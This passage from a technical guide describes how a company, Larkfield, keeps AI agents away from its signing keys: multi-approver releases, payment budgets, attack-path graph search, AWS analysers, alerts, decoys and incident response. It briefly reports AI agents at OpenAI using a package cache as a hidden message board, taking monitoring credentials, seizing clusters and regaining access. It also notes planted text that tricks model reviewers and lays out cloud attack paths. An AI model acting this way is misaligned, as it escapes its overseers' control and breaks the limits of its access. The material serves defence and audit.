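|---|---|---|
| Automatic | None | None |
| One approver | 66 hours 40 minutes (12 reviewers) | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Two approvers | 133 hours 20 minutes (23 reviewers) | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Threshold signing, two of three | 133 hours 20 minutes (23 reviewers) | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If Larkfield gave all 200 candidates to one reviewer, each would get 108 seconds, and the reviewer would soon click "approve" out of habit. Only five of the candidates are releases. The other 195 are test builds, which don't need a signature that customers trust. An agent gains nothing by passing off a release as a test build, since customers' computers would refuse to install it.

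Language models could, and probably should, review all 200. Larkfield lets such a reviewer block a release but never approve one, because text planted in the code might trick it into approving. Syed and colleagues treat their intrusion alerts the same way, letting an alert stop a payment but never taking the absence of an alert as authorisation.

A second human approver is worth having only if the two can fail separately. Suppose one approver catches 80% of malicious releases, and in 10% of attacks the page itself is false, so that nobody catches anything. With *k* approvers who otherwise judge independently, the share of malicious releases that get through is

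0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^*k*

That gives a risk of 28% with one approver, 13.6% with two and 10.7% with three. The third approver hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from all the approvers relying on the same page. Giving one of two approvers a different view of the release would reduce the risk more than adding a third.

Larkfield requires two approvers for releases. One uses the signing service's page, and the other uses a separate tool that reads the source repository and the build account directly. Both approvers use devices that run no agents, and each approval applies to only one digest. Login tokens have to be signed automatically because there are thousands an hour, so the service limits what each token can contain and how long it lasts.

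### Payments that agents prepare

A payment has no source code to rebuild, so the service needs another independent record of what Larkfield meant to pay. It collects requests from the finance agents' queue, each containing an invoice number, a payee and an amount. The service looks up the payee's address in a list that agents can't edit, builds the transaction itself and shows one approver the payee and amount taken from the finished transaction. Approving 20 payments a day at three minutes each takes an hour.

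The service also pays each invoice only once and enforces a daily budget. It has to deduct each payment from the budget before signing. If $10,000 remains and two requests for $8,000 arrive together, a service that checks both before deducting either will sign for $16,000. Syed and colleagues tested a prototype that handles such requests one at a time, and it kept to a budget of 100 units under 64 simultaneous attempts in each of 20 trials. When they compromised the source of the customers' instructions, malicious payments went through, but only up to the budget. The prototype used synthetic records and didn't read real blockchain transactions, so these results support the budget logic but are little evidence about the rest of a payment system.

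A budget limits losses only for its own period. With a budget of $40,000 a day, an undetected attacker could take $200,000 in a working week. Similarly, the $250,000 ceiling on Larkfield's payment address would not limit the total loss if a program topped up the address every night. A person outside the payment process therefore authorises each refill, using a key that the signing service can't use.

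## Testing the separation and responding when it fails

Larkfield's separation depends on dozens of policies, on settings in its build servers and containers, and on a few careful code reviewers. An engineer can undo any part of it with a change that looks harmless, so Larkfield needs a test that covers the whole arrangement and a plan for responding when the separation fails.

### Drawing the possible paths

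The test treats the company as points joined by arrows. Each point is either something an agent might control, such as a role, a program or a server, or a kind of signature the company wants to protect. An arrow from X to Y means that whoever controls X can control or obtain Y without anyone else's approval. They may do this through a policy, a shared password or an infected package.

Let *A* be the points that agents control from the start and *K* the protected signatures. Let *R*(*A*) be the points in *A* plus every point that can be reached from them by following arrows. The separation holds if

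*R*(*A*) ∩ *K* = ∅

that is, if no signature is reachable. To find *R*(*A*), start with *A*, add every point to which an arrow leads, and repeat until a round adds nothing. A person can do this on paper for ten points, and a short script can do it for thousands.

The arrows into a key come from its key policy, its grants, its callers' identity policies and any sharing through Resource Access Manager. AWS keeps the sharing permissions in a separate key policy. Only principals in the key's own account can read it, by calling `GetKeyPolicy` with the policy name `AWS_RAM`. A trust policy that lists a whole account needs an arrow from every principal in that account. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that this includes principals created after the policy.

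Some steps need more than a permission. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a catalogue of ways to gain extra permissions in AWS, gives the example of a caller who is allowed to change a program's code. The change achieves nothing unless somebody runs the program. Larkfield draws the arrow anyway, because somebody may start running the program later. This causes some false alarms, but each takes little time to investigate.

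### A path that no policy shows

Suppose Larkfield still had a single package cache for its agents and its release builds, and the builds did not check digests. This graph has ten points and nine arrows:

| From | To | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Test runner | The runner executes the agent's tests |
| Coding agent | Package cache | A flaw lets anyone who can download packages replace them |
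| Test runner | Package cache | The same flaw |
| Support agent | Payroll application | A malicious ticket reply exploits the application |
| Package cache | Release build | The build installs and runs packages from the cache |
| Release build | Release signature | The signing service signs what the build produces |
| Login server | Login signature | The server requests signed tokens |
| Signing service | Release signature | The service uses the release key |
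| Signing service | Login signature | The service uses the login key |

The two people who approve each release would not stop an infected package, because the source code they read is clean. The search starts from both agents:

| Round | Points added |
|---|---|
| Start | Coding agent, support agent |
| 1 | Test runner, package cache, payroll application |
| 2 | Release build |
| 3 | Release signature |

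No policy connects an agent to the key, but a coding agent can get a release signature in three steps.

Blocking the coding agents from the package cache removes the arrow between them, but when Larkfield repeats the search, it still reaches the signature, now in four steps, because the agents control the test runner, which can also write to the cache. Giving the release builds their own cache removes the arrow from the package cache to the release build. The search then stops after one round with five points, none of which is a signature.

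Some permitted flows also lead from agents towards a key but pass through a person's check, such as an engineer's review of each change a coding agent proposes. Larkfield draws these flows as dashed arrows, labels each with its check and leaves them out of the first search. A second search, with the dashed arrows included, finds a two-step path from a coding agent to the release signature, through the reviewed change and the release build. The path is permitted, so it isn't a failure, but it shows that the release key depends on the people who read the agents' code, so their devices and time need protecting.

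The search cannot find a path if nobody drew one of its arrows. An arrow may be missing because it represents a use nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents used a package cache as a message board. Larkfield asks an engineer who did not build the system to look for missing arrows, and a language model can help by suggesting more.

### What policy analysers prove

Policy analysers can fill in many of the arrows automatically. The strongest analysers use automated reasoning, which *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as using logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules. This method can establish that a requirement holds without trying every possible request. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer applies it to policies.

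AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that each external analyser has a zone of trust, either one account or a whole organisation, and doesn't report sharing inside that zone. If Larkfield chose its organisation as the zone, an engineer could give the code-agents account access to the release key and the analyser wouldn't report it. Larkfield therefore runs a separate, free analyser with only the keys account as its zone. This analyser should report the roles that the build, login and management accounts may take on, and the bucket from which customers download releases, and Larkfield investigates any other finding.

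A well-locked key can also block the analyser. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* shows that a key policy admitting only an administrator's role produces an "access denied" error in place of a result. Larkfield's key policy has this problem, so it needs another statement:

```json
{
  "Sid": "LetAnalyzerRead",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy", "kms:List*"],
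  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::400000000001:role/aws-service-role/access-analyzer.amazonaws.com/AWSServiceRoleForAccessAnalyzer"}
}
```

AWS (2025) added an internal analyser, which combines identity policies, resource policies, SCPs and RCPs to list every user and role in an organisation that can access a chosen resource. A key's owner would want this list, but the analyser does not yet cover keys. AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists the supported types as storage buckets, database snapshots, and DynamoDB tables and streams. Larkfield uses the analyser for the bucket that holds release candidates.

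AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, checks each tool call an agent makes against approved rules and flags paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. According to Pogorelec, it enforces those rules at AgentCore's gateway or in a sandbox called Strands Box. An agent that uses stolen credentials outside the gateway and sandbox would bypass these checks. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems.

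None of AWS's analysers would have found the path through the package cache, because they prove statements about policies and no policy describes that path.

### Path finders and their accuracy

Path finders search for chains of steps, whereas simpler tools judge each policy separately. BloodHound Enterprise, a commercial product from SpecterOps, has covered AWS since July 2026. It evaluates all the main policy types together, including SCPs and RCPs, and reads key policies and grants. SpecterOps claims near-zero false positives but publishes no detection rate. At launch the product did not cover AWS's container registry, so it could miss a path through a substituted image.

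Open-source tools have published figures, and the figures are mixed. Datadog Security Labs found that none of the tools it evaluated detected 27 of the 65 paths in its catalogue, or 42%. In April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five tools one by one. The article's author maintains one of them, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the test paths from its catalogue. The other 32 come from a public test set by the security company Bishop Fox and give a fairer comparison:

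| Tool | Paths found, out of 32 | Found the three-step role chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prowler | 31 (97%) | No |
| cloud-audit | 28 (88%) | No |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 (63%) | No |
| PMapper | 14 (44%) | Yes |
| CloudFox | 1 (3%) | Yes |

For a signing key, the last column matters at least as much as the score. Prowler missed only a chain in which one role assumes another, and such chains connect accounts. According to haitmg.pl, cloud-audit skipped the chain by design because it began with an administrator. PMapper is built to follow such chains, but it was last released in January 2022 and doesn't work with current versions of Python. Larkfield runs Prowler and PMapper together.

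The benchmark tested ways to gain more permissions, mostly within one account, so 97% is not the chance of finding a path to Larkfield's keys. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) is a more relevant test, with over 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS set-ups that include paths with several steps and paths between accounts. Larkfield can install some of these and count how many of the paths its tools find. The set-ups belong in a sandbox account, ideally in a separate organisation, and never near production.

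### Tests from inside an agent account

Larkfield also tests the separation by trying to break it. A refused request covers only one case, so it proves less than a policy analysis, but it tests the real system, including its networks. Larkfield's security team gives an authorised test role in the code-agents account permission to attempt each step below. Signing attempts use KMS's dry-run option, which checks permissions without producing a signature.

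| Attempt | Expected result | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with the release key | `AccessDeniedException` | `Sign`, in the code-agents log only |
| Create a grant on the release key | `AccessDeniedException` | `CreateGrant`, in the code-agents log only |
| Take on ReleaseRequester, ReleaseSigner or KeyAdmin | `AccessDenied` | `AssumeRole`, in the code-agents log only |
| Create a role without a permissions boundary | `AccessDenied` | `CreateRole`, in the code-agents log |
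| Request release-build with a GitHub token from an agent's branch | `AccessDenied` | `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, usually in the build log |
| Request the machine's credentials from an agent's container | No reply | The test program's own record |
| Upload a package to the release builds' cache | No connection | Network log |
| Connect to the signing service | No connection | Network log |

The keys account's log stays empty throughout. AWS records a successful cross-account call to KMS in both accounts, but it records refused calls and refused attempts to take on a role only in the caller's account. Someone watching only the keys account would therefore see nothing while an agent tried every role in it. AWS's *How can I get data to assist in troubleshooting IAM permission access* includes a query that lists one identity's refused requests, which an auditor can adapt to collect the evidence.

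A test can also pass for the wrong reason. The SCP on the code-agents account blocks every signing request, so the first test would pass even if the key policy let anyone sign. Larkfield therefore repeats the tests from an account without that SCP. The RCP on the keys account could also hide a faulty key policy, so Larkfield keeps a copy of that account with a worthless key and the same policies except the RCP. A request with a misspelt key name would fail whatever the policies were, so the test program first makes each request on the worthless key using a role that should be allowed.

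### Alerts and decoys

The alerts have to read every account's log, which is possible because Larkfield collects them all in its logs account. It has three rules:

- **Requests to the keys account.** Any request aimed at account 400000000001 from an account other than build, login or management raises an alert, whether or not AWS allowed it.
- **Entry to the keys account.** When another account takes on a role there, the log entry's identity type is `AWSAccount`, as AWS explains. Larkfield expects these entries from build and login. An entry from management means someone is using emergency access, so the system phones both key administrators.
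- **Changes to the protection.** New key policies, grants, trust policies and log settings all raise an alert.

Log settings belong on the list because an administrator can exclude KMS events from a log. Somebody might do this to save money, since Larkfield's login key produces thousands of entries an hour. The setting excludes every KMS event, including those for the release key, and AWS cannot recover the missing entries.

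Alerts inside the agents' accounts can give an earlier warning. Elastic, which sells security software, matched its alert rules to the July 2026 intrusion. One rule fires the first time an identity is used to look up its own details in AWS, a check thieves often run on newly stolen credentials. Another fires when the same access token is used from several network addresses. Elastic does not claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried.

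Decoys are credentials that no program needs, so any use of one is suspicious. Larkfield creates access keys with no permissions and leaves one in the coding agents' containers and another in their package cache. TrustedSec's *So… You Found AWS Access Keys (Part 1)* notes that an access key's ID reveals its account number. If the decoys had their own account, an attacker might recognise them by that number, so Larkfield creates them in the product account. A cautious attacker may leave them alone anyway, so an unused decoy is weak evidence of safety.

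### How often to run each check

AWS warns companies against reviewing agents' permissions only once a year, as they do for staff, because agents' permissions drift much faster. Recent intrusions happened even faster. One attacker gained administrator access in eight minutes, and OpenAI's agents took over several clusters in under 13 hours.

| Check | When |
|---|---|
| Policy check on a proposed change | Before every deployment |
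| Alerts and decoys | Continuously |
| Access analyser | Automatically, within about 30 minutes of most policy changes |
| Tests from the agents' accounts | Every hour, and after every policy or network change |
| Graph search | Monthly, and whenever agents get a new tool or shared service |
| Response exercise | Twice a year |

The check before deployment uses another part of Access Analyzer, which compares a proposed policy with the current one and reports any new access. It can also confirm that a policy does not allow specified operations. Larkfield's deployment stops if a policy would newly allow signing or creating grants. According to AWS, changing an RCP does not trigger a new analysis, and the next one may be up to 24 hours away, so Larkfield starts one by hand.

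Only the alerts and decoys might catch an eight-minute attack in progress. Even they may be too late, because AWS usually takes about five minutes to deliver a log entry, and a person then has to wake up and read it. When an agent account sends a request to the keys account, Larkfield's system therefore cuts off the whole agent account without waiting for a person. A false alarm stops up to 21 coding agents for about an hour, which is acceptable because no agent has a legitimate reason to make such a request.

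### Cutting off the agents

Responders start with the agents' credentials, including those AWS has already issued. AWS cannot cancel a temporary credential, but it evaluates the credential's permissions on each request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. Responders can therefore make the credential useless by denying all actions to it.

AWS's standard method attaches a policy to the role that denies requests from any session issued before a given time. This has several limits:

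- The policy does not affect anyone who takes on the role afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. Larkfield has to stop its launcher too.
- It does not affect permanent access keys. Nor is it enough to disable a stolen permanent key, because CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes attackers whose sessions outlived the key that created them.
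- Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* found that an identity able to edit permissions could undo denials placed on it, but could not undo an SCP.

Larkfield therefore keeps an SCP ready to attach to its agent accounts. AWS's *Revoke user access* likewise assumes a company has prepared a deny-all SCP and recommends automating the steps.

```json
{
  "Sid": "StopAgents",
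  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"ArnNotLike": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/IncidentResponse"
  }}
}
```

The exempt role lets responders stop the agents' containers, which keep running after they lose access to AWS and might still reach GitHub or the package cache. A permanent SCP prevents anyone in the agent accounts except the responders from changing or assuming that role.

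Policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect, so responders should confirm that access is cut off by trying a request that requires permission, such as listing files. `GetCallerIdentity`, the usual way to test credentials, succeeds even for a caller who is denied everything. Other providers can be slower. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that deleted Google keys kept working for 16 minutes on average.

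The SCP does not stop an agent that holds credentials for another account. Until Larkfield has ruled out that the agent has such credentials, its key administrators disable the release and payment keys, which they can re-enable at any time. Disabling the login key would lock every customer out of the payroll application, so they disable it only if they have evidence that somebody has misused it.

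### Preserving the logs

Responders next secure the evidence before anyone rebuilds a machine or deletes a container. They copy the agents' session records, the disks of affected machines and the package cache logs to the logs account. No agent can read that account, and its storage is set so that nobody, including administrators, can delete or change a record for a year. The protection also has to cover the monitoring tools, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tools.

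Larkfield then compares KMS's log, which shows each call to the release key but not the resulting signature, with the signing service's record of the digest of each release it signs. If KMS logged 12 signatures in a month and the service recorded 11, someone may have obtained a signature without going through the service, although a retry after a network error could also explain the difference. If the attacker took over the signing service, its records are unreliable and every signature since the break-in is suspect.

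### Deciding whether to replace the keys

Replacing every key after every incident sounds safe, but it is disruptive, and it does not help if the attacker never had a key. The evidence decides:

| What Larkfield finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The key never left KMS, and every signature matches an approved request | Keeps the key |
| The key never left KMS, but someone obtained a wrongful signature | Closes the path and revokes the signature |
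| An agent could have read a copy of the key outside KMS | Replaces the key |
| The logs for the period are missing or unreliable | Replaces the key |

Microsoft's loss of a signing key shows why the last row is strict. The company never found out how it lost the key, partly because it no longer had the logs.

Larkfield applies a stricter rule to the payment key because nobody can reverse a payment. On any credible suspicion that the key is compromised, Larkfield creates a new one and moves the remaining money to the new address. It can replace the login key within minutes, and customers then have to sign in again.

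The release key takes longest to replace because 9,000 customers' computers trust it. Larkfield first re-signs all its supported releases with a new key. It then uses the old key one last time, to sign an update that makes customers' computers trust the new key and stop trusting the old one. A customer who does not install this update remains exposed, so Larkfield also has to contact customers directly.

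### Revoking signatures

Larkfield can keep its release key after a wrongful signature made inside KMS if customers' computers can reject that signature alone. Its update program downloads a list of forbidden digests and refuses any file whose digest is on the list. This works if Larkfield knows exactly which files the attacker got KMS to sign.

If Larkfield does not know, it can use the times in the transparency log. It tells the update program to reject everything the old key signed after the break-in began. Releases signed earlier remain valid, and Larkfield re-signs the few genuine later ones. Without the log's times, it would have to reject everything the old key signed.

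Forged login tokens stop working when the payroll application stops accepting the old login key. Larkfield can't reverse a payment, but a stablecoin's issuer can sometimes freeze the money if Larkfield calls quickly.

Before the agents run again, Larkfield removes the access they used and repeats the graph search and the tests. OpenAI's agents got back online through the rebuilt package cache because the access they had used earlier was still in place.

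### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should accept the separation only if Larkfield can produce all of this evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lists of keys and agents are complete | The auditor's own search finds nothing missing |
| No unguarded path leads from an agent to a signature | The dated graph and the search result |
| Every dashed arrow has a check and a person responsible for it | Their names, and recent examples of changes or payments they refused |
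| An analyser treats every other account as an outsider to the keys account | Its settings, with no unexplained findings and no errors |
| The tests can fail | A recent run in which the same requests succeeded on the worthless key |
| The logs include KMS and are out of agents' reach | The log settings and the storage policy |
| The alerts work | The auditor has a test role make a forbidden request and times the response |
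| Larkfield can cut off its agents | The time this took in the last exercise |
| Larkfield can replace each key | The date of the last rehearsal for each |
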